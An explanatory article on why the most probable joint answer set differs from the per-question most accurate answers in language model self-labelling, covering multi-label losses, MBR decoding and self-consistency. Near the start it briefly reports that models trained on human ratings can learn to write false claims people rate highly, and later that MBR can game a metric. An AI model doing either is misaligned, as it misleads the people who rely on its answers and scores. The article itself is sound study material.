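# Jointly Consistent Answers versus Per-Question Accuracy in Language Model Self-Improvement

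## What is the difference between the most probable set of answers and the most accurate one?

Self-improvement means further training a language model on material it has produced or labelled itself. In a simple version, the model receives a batch of questions without an answer key, picks an answer to each, and then trains on its picks as though they were correct. It can search for the answer set (one answer to each question) with the highest probability as a whole, or it can take the most probable answer to each question separately. Both methods use the same model's probabilities, but they sometimes choose different answers. When they do, the set that is most probable as a whole can never have more correct answers on average, according to those probabilities, than the set chosen question by question.

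### Why anyone wants labels without an answer key

Normally, people write example answers or rate the ones a language model gives, and developers train the model to match these labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the model can learn to copy people's mistakes or to write false claims that people rate highly. Both problems may get worse on harder tasks, where people are less able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

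Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, measured this by asking five annotators which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The annotators' labels never contradicted one another, but they were right on only 60% of a hundred test examples and 53.8% of the 48 examples meant for training, where guessing at random would get 50%. A language model working from labels it had generated itself reached about 80%, the same as with the true labels. Few people practise guessing gender from prose, so the task probably overstates the model's advantage over humans.

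Experts also make mistakes when they write questions about their own subjects. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. They could confirm only 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 that had a flaw in the question, the answer or the worked solution, and could not settle the remaining 689. Physicists working with Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked 202 of the exam's physics questions, looking only at those a leading model had failed on every attempt. They still threw out 86 because the question or its reference solution was defective. In a separate test on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one more. These are exam questions, not training labels, and ordinary material surely has fewer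 errors. But the hardest questions are also the ones for which a developer would most like labels that don't depend on people.

This is why researchers are interested in label-free elicitation, often called unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to do a task as well as it can without correct answers from an outside source. The hope, as Wen and colleagues put it, is that a model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness from text, so further training only has to bring them out. An ordinary training set consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ*), where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ* is its correct answer. In label-free elicitation, the model gets only the questions x₁, …, xₙ and has to estimate the answers.

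### How a model gives a probability to a whole answer set

Work of this kind usually starts from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token after any given text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

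The simplest way to get an answer from a base model is zero-shot prompting. The prompt x contains the question, perhaps with a line describing the task, and the answer is the continuation y with the highest probability p(y | x). For a yes-or-no question, this means comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Base models are not good at this. Wen and colleagues used a carefully tuned zero-shot prompt on three standard tests, and accuracy was still often no better than guessing.

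Few-shot prompting usually works better. The prompt opens with several answered questions and ends with the new one, so the model can pick up from the examples what kind of answer the task calls for. With an answer key, the examples carry correct answers (a "golden" few-shot prompt). Without one, an option is to use the model's own earlier answers as the examples. The probability of an answer to one question then depends on the answers to the other questions above it in the prompt.

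That dependence is what lets a model score an answer set as a whole. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 on a first question. With that question and the answer "True" in the prompt, it gives "True" 0.9 on a second. The pair (True, True) then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, extend the same multiplication to any number of questions:

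p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, and all earlier questions with their answers)

The left-hand side also depends on the questions, which the notation omits for brevity. The joint distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible answer sets. In principle, the product should be the same for any order of the questions. Real language models only approximate this, so Gadetsky and colleagues average over different orders.

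The marginal probability of an answer is its probability on one question, whatever the answers to the others turn out to be. To get it, add up the probabilities of every answer set that contains the answer:

pᵢ(a) = sum of p(y) over all answer sets y with yᵢ = a

If the order of the questions made no difference, any question could go first in the product, and the marginal probability of an answer would equal its zero-shot probability. In practice the two can differ, because the other questions in a prompt may change how the model interprets the task.

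### Two ways to choose and two ways to score

The joint mode, also called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) assignment, is the answer set y with the highest joint probability p(y). The marginal modes are the answer set formed by choosing, for each question i, the answer a with the highest pᵢ(a), regardless of how the chosen answers fit together.

Both notions predate language models and come up in multi-label classification, where a program attaches several yes-or-no tags to one item, such as topics to a news story. In *Joint Mode Estimation in Multi-Label Classification by Chaining*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier pair each notion with a way of scoring. The scores are losses, so lower is better. Reversed so that higher is better, they are two kinds of accuracy.

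Per-question accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. If ŷ is the chosen answer set and y* is the correct one, this is the number of positions where ŷᵢ = yᵢ*, divided by the number of questions, n. Hamming loss is one minus this accuracy.

Exact-set accuracy is 1 if every answer in the set is right (ŷ = y*) and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many cases, it is the probability of a perfect set. The subset 0/1 loss is one minus exact-set accuracy. A set with nine right answers out of ten has a per-question accuracy of 0.9 but an exact-set accuracy of 0, the same as a set with ten wrong answers.

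Nobody can compute either score without the answer key. But a model's probabilities give an expected value for each score, assuming each answer set is correct as often as the joint distribution implies. Expected per-question accuracy is then the average of the marginal probabilities pᵢ(ŷᵢ), and expected exact-set accuracy is p(ŷ). If the model's probabilities are badly wrong, either actual score can be higher or lower than expected.

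### Mayonnaise, mustard and ketchup

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the most probable set of answers differs from the most accurate one. The example has two questions about the same person: what sauce goes on a burger, and what sauce goes with fries? The joint distribution is below, with the very small entries set to zero, as in the paper's own calculation.

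| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

The joint mode is mayo on both, which has probability 0.30. No other pair has more than 0.175. Qiu and colleagues use "coherence" to mean the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability, so mayo on both is also the most coherent answer set. Its coherence is about −1.74, compared with about −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

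The totals along the edges are the marginal probabilities, and mayo has the lowest one for both the burger and the fries. On the burger, mustard has 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.35 and mayo has 0.30. On the fries, ketchup has 0.35 and mayo has 0.30. "Other" also has 0.35 on each, so there are four equally good sets of marginal modes. This section uses mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries as the example.

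In a group of a thousand people whose habits match the table, 300 put mayo on both their burgers and their fries. The other 700 never use mayo and are split evenly among the four remaining pairs, with 175 people in each. Guessing "mayo, mayo" for everyone gets both answers right for 300 people and both wrong for 700, which makes 600 correct answers out of 2,000. Guessing "mustard, ketchup" gets both answers right for only 175 people, but it also gets one right for the 175 who use mustard on their burgers and something else on their fries, and one right for the 175 who use ketchup on their fries and something else on their burgers. That makes 700 correct answers.

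| Answer set | Chance both are right | Chance exactly one is right | Chance neither is right | Expected correct answers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo, mayo (joint mode) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mustard, ketchup (marginal modes) | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.70 |

The marginal modes have a higher expected per-question accuracy than the joint mode (35% versus 30%), but the joint mode is more likely to get every answer in the set right (30% versus 17.5%).

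Mayo is probably wrong on either question, but the 0.70 probability against it is split among four rival pairs, each with less than 0.30. A search for the most probable pair compares mayo with each rival separately, so it picks mayo. Per-question accuracy also counts the overlap between rivals, so a guess of mustard is right about the burger whether the fries come with ketchup or something else.

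Taking one answer from each pair doesn't help much here. Mustard on the burger and mayo on the fries has 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 expected correct answers, which falls between the other two, but nobody in the table eats that combination, so the pair is never entirely right. The result doesn't depend on the ties, either. If mustard and ketchup had probability 0.19 and the other three non-mayo pairs had 0.17 each, mustard and ketchup would be the only marginal modes, but mayo and mayo would still be the joint mode.

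The gap can also occur when each question has only two options, which matters because much self-labelling consists of marking statements true or false. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) gives a case with three yes-or-no labels where the marginal modes are all yes and the joint mode is all no. Such cases are easy to build. For example, suppose "all three statements are false" has probability 0.28, "all three are true" has probability 0.18, and each of the three ways for exactly two to be true has probability 0.18. Each statement is then true with probability 0.54. Marking everything true gives 1.62 expected correct answers out of three, against 1.38 for marking everything false, yet "all false" is the most probable set.

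### Neither choice is a mistake

If a customer will return the tray unless both sauces are right, the kitchen should send mayo and mayo, which is the joint mode. If the customer pays for each correct sauce separately, the kitchen should send mustard and ketchup, which are the marginal modes. The joint mode has the highest expected exact-set accuracy of any answer set, and the marginal modes have the highest expected per-question accuracy. In a case like this one, no single answer set has the highest of both.

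Trained classifiers show the same split. *MLCBART* (2026) reports that its multi-label method, which predicts all of an item's labels jointly, beat its competitors at getting the whole set right. Methods that handled one label at a time generally did better on Hamming loss than all the joint methods in the comparison. The definitions give reason to expect this, though in any real test some of the difference may come from how well each method learned its probabilities.

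Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, complained that researchers in their field kept testing new methods on many scores at once without stating which score the method was meant to optimise, which gave the misleading impression that one method could be best for all of them. The complaint applies to self-improvement as well. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the answer to a randomly drawn question is correct, which is per-question accuracy, but their procedure raises coherence, the log-probability of the whole answer set. In their own example, maximising coherence selects mayo and mayo, which gets 0.1 fewer answers right, on average, for every two questions than the most accurate set does.

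## When do the two choices differ, and how much accuracy can be lost?

In the sauces example, the joint mode's per-question accuracy is five percentage points lower than that of the marginal modes. For other joint distributions, the loss ranges from zero to nearly 100 points. Its size depends on how the answers are linked, which the marginal probabilities alone don't determine.

### Each choice is the best at its own score

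The expected per-question accuracy of an answer set is the average of its answers' marginal probabilities. This holds even when the answers depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. For any answer set ŷ:

expected per-question accuracy of ŷ = (1/n) × [p₁(ŷ₁) + p₂(ŷ₂) + … + pₙ(ŷₙ)]

Each answer appears in only one term. Changing the third answer, for example, changes only p₃(ŷ₃), so the total is highest when every answer is its question's marginal mode, the answer with the highest marginal probability. This argument does not assume that the questions are independent. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point for yes-or-no labels.

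Dependence between answers matters when working out the marginal probabilities. It also affects how much the score varies around its average, because linked answers tend to be right or wrong together.

The joint mode maximizes exact-set accuracy because the chance that every answer in ŷ is right is p(ŷ), and the joint mode is by definition the set with the highest p(ŷ).

Regret is the expected score lost by using a rule that is optimal for a different score. For per-question accuracy, the joint mode's regret is the expected accuracy of the marginal modes minus that of the joint mode.

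### When the two choices agree

If the questions are independent, the joint probability of an answer set is the product p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × pₙ(yₙ). Choosing the most probable answer to each question maximizes this product, so the joint mode consists of the marginal modes and there is no regret.

The choices also agree when the joint mode has a probability above 1/2. An answer's marginal probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that contain it, so it is at least as high as the probability of any one of those sets. Each answer in the joint mode therefore has a marginal probability above 1/2, which makes it the most probable answer to its question. Dembczyński and colleagues prove both results for yes-or-no labels, and the same reasoning works with more than two options.

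Suppose the joint mode has probability p below 1/2 and differs from the marginal modes on t of the n questions. When the joint mode is the correct set, it gets t more questions right than the marginal modes. Otherwise, it gets at most t fewer right. Its regret is therefore at most (t/n) × (1 − 2p). A joint mode with probability 0.45 can lose no more than ten percentage points, but one with probability 0.01 could lose almost all of the marginal modes' accuracy.

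In large batches, the joint mode's probability is usually below 1/2, so it doesn't guarantee that the two choices agree. If a model is 99% sure of every answer and the questions are independent, the probability of the whole set falls below 1/2 at the 69th question. The two choices still agree in this case because the questions are independent.

*Fast-dLLM++* (Kasa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves another condition, which needs only the marginal probabilities. The paper studies diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in several words at once. This is fast, but when each word is chosen separately, the words may not fit together.

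Let c₁, …, cₙ be the marginal probabilities of the marginal modes, and let c be the lowest of them. The probability that at least one of these answers is wrong is at most S = (1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ), so the marginal modes have a joint probability of at least 1 − S. Any other set of answers differs from them on at least one question, so its joint probability is at most 1 − c. If S < c, the marginal modes are therefore more probable than any other set, which makes them the joint mode.

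When all n answers have the same marginal probability c, the condition becomes c > n/(n + 1). Each answer's probability must exceed 66.7% when there are two answers, 90.9% when there are ten, and 99% when there are a hundred. A batch of hard questions will rarely meet this condition. Kasa and colleagues show that no stronger guarantee is possible from the marginal probabilities alone.

The independence condition can also be loosened a little. Multiplying the marginal probabilities together gives the joint distribution that would hold if the questions were independent. The gap is the difference in probability between the two most probable sets of answers under this product distribution. Kasa and colleagues prove that the product's most probable set is also the true joint mode if the real joint distribution is within half the gap of the product in total variation, which is the largest difference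 between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For ten yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence in each, the permitted distance is about 0.155. For a hundred, it is about 0.00001, so even a very weak dependence between the answers is enough to void the guarantee.

Marginal probabilities can't show how strongly answers depend on each other. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) compares four independent fair coins with four coins that always land with exactly two heads. Every coin in both groups has a 50% chance of heads, but the second group shares 1.415 bits of information and the first shares none.

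They also measured shared information in four diffusion language models, using blocks of four neighbouring tokens. In three of the models, when the marginal probabilities allowed a block more than one bit of shared information, the block typically had about half the maximum allowed. The fourth model's results were less regular. Neighbouring words are surely more tightly linked than the answers to separate questions, so these figures don't apply to a labelling batch, but they show that independence is a poor default assumption about a language model's outputs.

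### The worst case for yes-or-no questions

Dembczyński and colleagues prove that, for any set of n answers, the per-question error rate is at most the exact-set error rate and at least that rate divided by n. For example, if a set of ten answers has a 90% chance of containing an error, the expected share of wrong answers could be anywhere from 9% to 90%.

The joint mode can be close to the bad end of that range. Suppose a document makes ten statements. If it is genuine, all ten are true. If it is fabricated, either none is true or exactly one is, which could be any of the ten. That gives twelve possible answer sets. Let each have a probability of about 1/12, with "all true" slightly more likely than the others.

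"All true" is then the joint mode, although there is an 11/12 chance that the document is made up. Each statement is true in only two of the twelve sets, the one where every statement is true and the one where it alone is true, so marking everything true has an expected accuracy of 2/12 (16.7%). Marking everything false has an expected accuracy of 10/12 (83.3%).

With n statements there are n + 2 sets. The joint mode's expected accuracy is 2/(n + 2) and the marginal modes' is n/(n + 2), so the regret is (n − 2)/(n + 2). Because "all true" has a small lead, the regret can get arbitrarily close to this value but cannot reach it.

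| Yes-or-no questions | Joint mode | Marginal modes | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 66.7 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 96.1 |

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues published this construction in 2010 in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification*. Their full proof that nothing worse is possible with more than three questions followed in 2012.

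That proof's main idea is easiest to see when the two choices disagree on every question. Suppose the joint mode is "all true", with probability p, and the marginal modes are "all false". When everything is true, "all false" gets n fewer questions right than "all true". When everything is false, it gets n more right, but no set is more probable than the joint mode, so this one has probability at most p and at best the two cases cancel out. The next best sets for "all false" have one true statement, and it gets n − 2 more questions right on each. There are only n of these sets, each with probability at most p.

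If p is above 1/(n + 2), the joint mode has more probability than it needs to stay ahead, and the regret shrinks. If p is lower, some of the probability has to go to sets with two or more true statements, where "all false" wins by at most n − 4. The regret is therefore largest at p = 1/(n + 2). For choices that disagree on only some of the questions, Dembczyński and colleagues use linear programming, a method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints.

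The formula is slightly too low for very small batches. The intermediate results give a worst-case loss of 1/6 for two questions and 2/9 for three. The worst case for three questions occurs when three sets of answers are almost equally likely: all false (slightly the most likely), only the first two true, and all true.

The loss can be even larger on open-ended questions, because a single question can split the probability among many answers. Suppose a model is 99% sure that its answers to nine questions are all correct. If they are, it considers 100 answers to a tenth question equally likely, perhaps because they are different wordings of the same idea. Each of these 100 answer sets has probability 0.0099. The remaining 0.01 falls on one set that gives a different answer to all ten questions. That set is the joint mode, with an expected accuracy of 1%. The marginal modes include the nine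 likely answers and have an expected accuracy of 89.2%. With no limit on the number of options, the regret for n questions can come arbitrarily close to (n − 1)/n, which is 90 points for ten questions.

### How marginal modes can fail as a set

Choosing the marginal modes can lower exact-set accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. Dembczyński and colleagues prove this with a distribution like the following one for ten statements. "Only the first is true" and its opposite, "all except the first are true", each have a probability of about 0.49, with the former slightly more likely. "None is true" has the remaining 0.02. Each statement is therefore more likely to be false than true, so the marginal modes mark all ten false, which is correct with a probability of only 0.02, compared with about 0.49 for the most likely set.

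Every statement is then false with a probability of about 0.51, so the marginal modes are all false. They have a 2% chance of all being right, compared with 49% for the joint mode. Choosing them over the joint mode therefore lowers the chance of getting every answer right by 47 points, while raising per-question accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 50.8% to 51%. This loss can approach 50 points but never reach it, because the two choices agree once the joint mode has a probability of 1/2.

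Marginal modes can also be logically impossible. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each claim is more likely false than true, so the marginal modes mark all three false, which contradicts the premise that one is true. This answer set still has the highest expected per-question accuracy, because it always gets two of the three claims right, or 66.7%. The best consistent set marks the first claim true and the others false, and its expected accuracy is (0.40 + 0.65 + 0.75)/3 = 60%. Requiring consistency therefore lowers expected accuracy by 6.7 percentage points but raises the chance of getting all three claims right from zero to 40%.

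Diffusion language models can make this kind of mistake when they fill in words separately. In an example from Asadov and colleagues, a two-word blank should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that draws each word from its own marginal distribution will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Dembczyński and colleagues point out that engineers face the same choice when they decode noisy messages. Decoding each bit separately gives the fewest wrong bits on average, but the result may not be a valid codeword.

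The same pattern appears in two philosophical puzzles about rational belief. The first is the lottery paradox, from Henry Kyburg's *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but together those beliefs imply that no ticket wins. Choosing the marginal mode for each ticket gives "every ticket loses", which is correct for exactly 999 tickets but never correct as a whole. Naming a winner is consistent, but is correct for only 998.002 tickets on average. The second puzzle is from David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), which describes an author who stands by every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book must contain an error. If the book has 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 5% chance that it has no errors.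 If the batch also includes the question "Does this book contain an error?", choosing the marginal modes means accepting all 300 claims and answering yes, which is a contradiction. Choosing the joint mode means accepting all 300 and answering no, which is consistent but has about a 95% chance of being wrong on the added question. Kyburg's solution was to drop the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept both together.

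### Two meanings of "max-marginal"

The term "max-marginal" can refer to either choice, depending on who uses it. It sometimes means a question's marginal mode, which is the answer with the highest probability after summing over the possible answers to the other questions.

In work on graphical models, which represent a joint distribution as a network of linked variables, the max-marginal of an answer is usually the probability of the single best answer set that contains it:

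max-marginal of answer a to question i = the highest p(y) over all answer sets y with yᵢ = a

The only difference is that a maximum replaces the sum, but choosing the answer with the highest value for each question now gives the joint mode. The three claims show the difference:

| Claim | True, summed | False, summed | True, best single set | False, best single set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
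| Second | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Comparing the sums gives "false" for every claim. Comparing the best single sets gives "true" for the first claim and "false" for the others, which is the joint mode. Choosing each answer by its best single set always gives the joint mode when there is only one, because each of the mode's answers belongs to the most probable set and any other answer belongs only to less probable sets. When two sets tie for the highest probability, choosing question by question can mix their answers into a set that is not a joint mode.

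### Does the conflict matter in practice?

Multi-label classifiers show the trade-off, but it is far smaller than the worst case allows. In the 2010 paper, Dembczyński and colleagues generated data with three yes-or-no labels and compared two methods. One trained a separate classifier for each label. The other treated each combination of labels as a single class and predicted the most probable one, which amounts to looking for the joint mode.

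When the labels were independent, the separate classifiers and the combination method both got about 58% of the labels and 19% of the complete sets right. When the labels depended on one another, the separate classifiers got more labels right (61.0% versus 57.7%), but the combination method got more complete sets right (39.0% versus 26.3%).

They also took marginal modes from the combination method's own probabilities, which reduced the share of wrong labels on all eight real datasets they used, by up to 3.7 percentage points. The modified method also smoothed the probabilities, so switching to marginal modes may not account for all of the improvement.

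With 14 labels per item, the worst-case regret would be 75 points. In 2012, Dembczyński and colleagues tested several methods on a real yeast dataset with that many labels. A combination method got 79.0% of the labels right, only 1.2 points fewer than separate classifiers. It got 24.9% of complete sets right, compared with 15.9% for separate classifiers. Two of the four datasets they tested showed no visible conflict between the two scores, and the best methods did well on both.

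Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, argue that the two losses conflict less in learning than earlier theory suggests. That theory assumes that the joint distribution is known and that a classifier can represent any rule, but real classifiers can represent only some rules and learn from a limited number of examples. Wu and Zhu therefore derived upper bounds on the error of classifiers trained directly on one loss or the other.

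For a classifier trained on Hamming loss, the part of the upper bound on its Hamming loss that reflects limited data does not grow with the number of labels, and the bound on its exact-set error grows at most in proportion to that number. For a classifier trained on exact-set accuracy, the limited-data part of both bounds grows with the square root of the number of labels. Exact-set accuracy is also harder to fit during training. Wu and Zhu conclude that with few labels, training on Hamming loss may be the better way to get complete sets right. They acknowledge that the bounds on exact-set error are often too loose to compare directly, so these bounds are better evidence about the effect of adding labels than about which method is more accurate.

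Their tests on six datasets fit that account. Training on Hamming loss gave better per-label accuracy on all six. It also gave better exact-set accuracy on the three datasets with five or six labels, where the largest gap was 62.8% to 51.5%. On a dataset with 53 labels, its exact-set accuracy was slightly higher (14.3% to 13.3%), but the difference was within the noise. Training for exact-set accuracy did better on that measure on the datasets with 101 labels (11.1% to 7.9%) and 159 labels (19.8% to 19.0%).

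These results are consistent with the proofs. The joint mode of the true distribution has the highest exact-set accuracy, but a classifier trained to find that mode may not find it. Wu and Zhu leave open whether their training loss is good enough to do so. They describe their analysis as complementary to the earlier one, which covers how to choose a prediction from an existing probability model.

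A language model labelling a batch of questions already has its probabilities, so the proofs apply to its choice of answers, measured by those probabilities. They don't establish that the chosen set is the joint mode or that the joint probabilities are accurate. Ten yes-or-no questions have ten marginal probabilities to estimate, but their full joint distribution has 1,023 free values. A search for the joint mode can therefore go wrong in many more places, and these errors can lower per-question accuracy without raising exact-set accuracy.

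## What do minimum Bayes risk decoding and self-consistency optimise?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution. It can pick the joint mode or the marginal modes, depending on the loss. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most frequent final answer. It is a special case of MBR decoding that picks a marginal mode.

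### A choice that depends on the loss

People usually judge a speech recogniser by how many words it gets wrong, so the transcript most likely to be perfect isn't always the best one to print. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, traces MBR in this field to work by Goel and Byrne in 2000, and its use in machine translation to Kumar and Byrne in 2004. The rule itself comes from statistical decision theory. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write it as follows, where L(y, ŷ) is the loss from choosing ŷ when the right output is y:

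MBR output = the ŷ with the lowest sum, over all possible outputs y, of p(y | x) × L(y, ŷ)

Many papers replace the loss with a utility u(y, ŷ) and maximise the sum instead, which gives the same result.

A language model can produce far too many texts for anyone to compute this exactly. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, call the problem "doubly intractable", because it takes a search over every possible text and, for each of them, a sum over every possible text. The practical version uses samples:

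1. Draw N outputs from the model.
2. Make a list of candidates, usually the same N outputs.
3. Compare each candidate with every sampled output and average the utility.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

If the samples are y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᴺ⁾, step 3 computes:

estimated utility of ŷ = (1/N) × [u(y⁽¹⁾, ŷ) + … + u(y⁽ᴺ⁾, ŷ)]

Bertsch and colleagues recommend separate samples for steps 1 and 2 when N is small compared with the number of possible outputs. The outputs in step 1 should represent the model's whole distribution, while the candidates in step 2 only need to be good.

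When the output is an answer set, MBR can return either the joint mode or the marginal modes, depending on the utility. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected utility is the expected exact-set accuracy, so MBR returns the joint mode. If the utility is the number of matching answers, MBR maximises expected per-question accuracy and returns the marginal modes.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) proves both results for language models whose text a program can convert into a label or a set of labels. For sets, the second rule is to include an item if at least half of the sampled responses include it. Computational biologists use a similar rule called the "centroid estimator".

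The choice of utility matters for the same reason as the choice of score in the previous section. Bertsch and colleagues advise using the same measure that will be used to evaluate the output, since MBR tends to improve that measure most. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, warns that MBR can game a measure, raising the score without improving the text. With BLEU, a common translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share, MBR favours sentences that are too short.

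### Choosing only from sampled answers

Step 2 usually limits the choice to outputs the model has produced, which can change the result. In the earlier example of three claims, exactly one of which is true, the marginal modes are "all false". A model that follows the exactly-one rule never produces that set of answers, so the set is never a candidate. Counting matching answers then selects "only the first is true", whose expected accuracy is 6.7 percentage points lower than that of "all false".

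The restriction therefore rules out combinations that the model never produces, but lowers per-question accuracy somewhat. The rule still doesn't search for the joint mode. In the sauce example, some people do choose mustard and ketchup, so that pair will appear among the samples and still beat mayo and mayo.

Tomov and colleagues measured the effect on questions with several correct answers, such as which oceans border the United States. They drew 20 responses per question from each of four models and converted each response into a set of answers. They compared the most frequent set, the sampled set with the fewest expected errors, and a new set built by majority vote on each item. The table gives the average number of items on which the chosen set differed from the correct one.

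| Model | Most frequent set | Best sampled set | Majority vote on each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

The three columns use the same samples, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of the rules. Voting on each item made the fewest errors with every model. Most of the gain came from dropping the restriction to sampled sets, since the best sampled set was only slightly better than the most frequent one, and slightly worse with Qwen3 4B.

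Part of the advantage comes from leaving answers out. If one response is "Pacific", another "Atlantic" and a third "Indian", no ocean has a majority, so the vote returns an empty set even though every response named an ocean. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way for a model to abstain, though it is less useful to someone who needs an answer.

When there are many questions, sampling also finds the marginal modes more reliably than the joint mode. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one answer on each of a hundred independent yes-or-no questions. The joint mode then has a probability of about 0.00003, so a thousand sampled answer sets would probably not include it. If all the samples differ, each one matches only itself, and exact match gives them all the same score. But the same thousand samples would estimate each marginal probability to within about one percentage point.

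### Self-consistency as a vote over reasoning

When a language model reasons before answering, its output has two parts, a chain of reasoning z and a final answer a. The model gives a probability to each combination of the two. The probability of the answer alone is the sum over all the chains that lead to it:

m(a | x) = sum of p(z, a | x) over all chains z

Self-consistency estimates this sum by sampling chains and counting how often each final answer appears. It then returns the most common answer. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this is MBR with a utility of 1 when two outputs have the same final answer, even if their reasoning differs, and 0 otherwise. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer with the highest m(a | x).

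For a single question, the most probable combination of chain and answer is a joint mode, while the answer that wins the vote is a marginal mode. If only the final answer counts, the vote is the better choice according to the model's own probabilities. An answer can win because many different chains lead to it, even if each chain is improbable.

Suppose a model has eleven possible chains of reasoning for a question. One chain, with probability 0.20, leads to answer A. Three chains, each with probability 0.15, lead to B, and seven, each with probability 0.05, lead to C. The totals are 0.20 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.35 for C. The most probable chain gives A, which has the lowest total, while the vote gives B.

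### Sharpening chains or sharpening answers

A program can move gradually from sampling towards the most probable chain by raising each chain's probability to a power β, the inverse temperature, and rescaling so the results add up to 1. Setting β to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and large values concentrate them on the joint mode.

In the example, A's weight becomes 0.20^β and B's becomes 3 × 0.15^β. A overtakes B when (0.20/0.15)^β is more than 3, which happens when β is above log 3 / log(4/3), or about 3.8. If the program instead adds up the chain probabilities for each answer before applying the power, B stays ahead at every value of β.

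| β | Power first, then sum (A / B / C) | Sum first, then power (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 45% / 35% | 20% / 45% / 35% |
| 2 | 32% / 54% / 14% | 11% / 55% / 34% |
| 4 | 51% / 48% / 1% | 3% / 71% / 26% |
| 8 | 77% / 23% / 0% | 0% / 88% / 12% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the first order to get better answers from base models without training. The algorithm generates a text, cuts it at a random point, and generates a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, each raised to the power β. After enough repetitions, whole texts appear in proportion to their sharpened probabilities.

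Lowering a model's temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token texts. One text starts with "a" and has probability 0.40, and two start with "b" and have probability 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but rescaling them wouldn't change the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a total of 0.125. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives 0.16 and 0.25, which makes "b" more likely, because low temperature sums the probabilities of the possible continuations before it applies the power.

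On 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with Karan and Du's method. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought it to 78.5%. Karan and Du's method needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same sharpened distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

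Karan and Du got their best results at β = 4.0, just past the point where the example switches from B to A. The closeness is a coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented, but it shows that a power of 4 can reverse a vote. A smaller power may be enough with real chains. If one chain is a hundred times as probable as each of a thousand others that share a different answer, the switch comes at β = 1.5. Accuracy in Karan and Du's tests changed little for powers above 2. They also note that the most probable text need not have the best reasoning.

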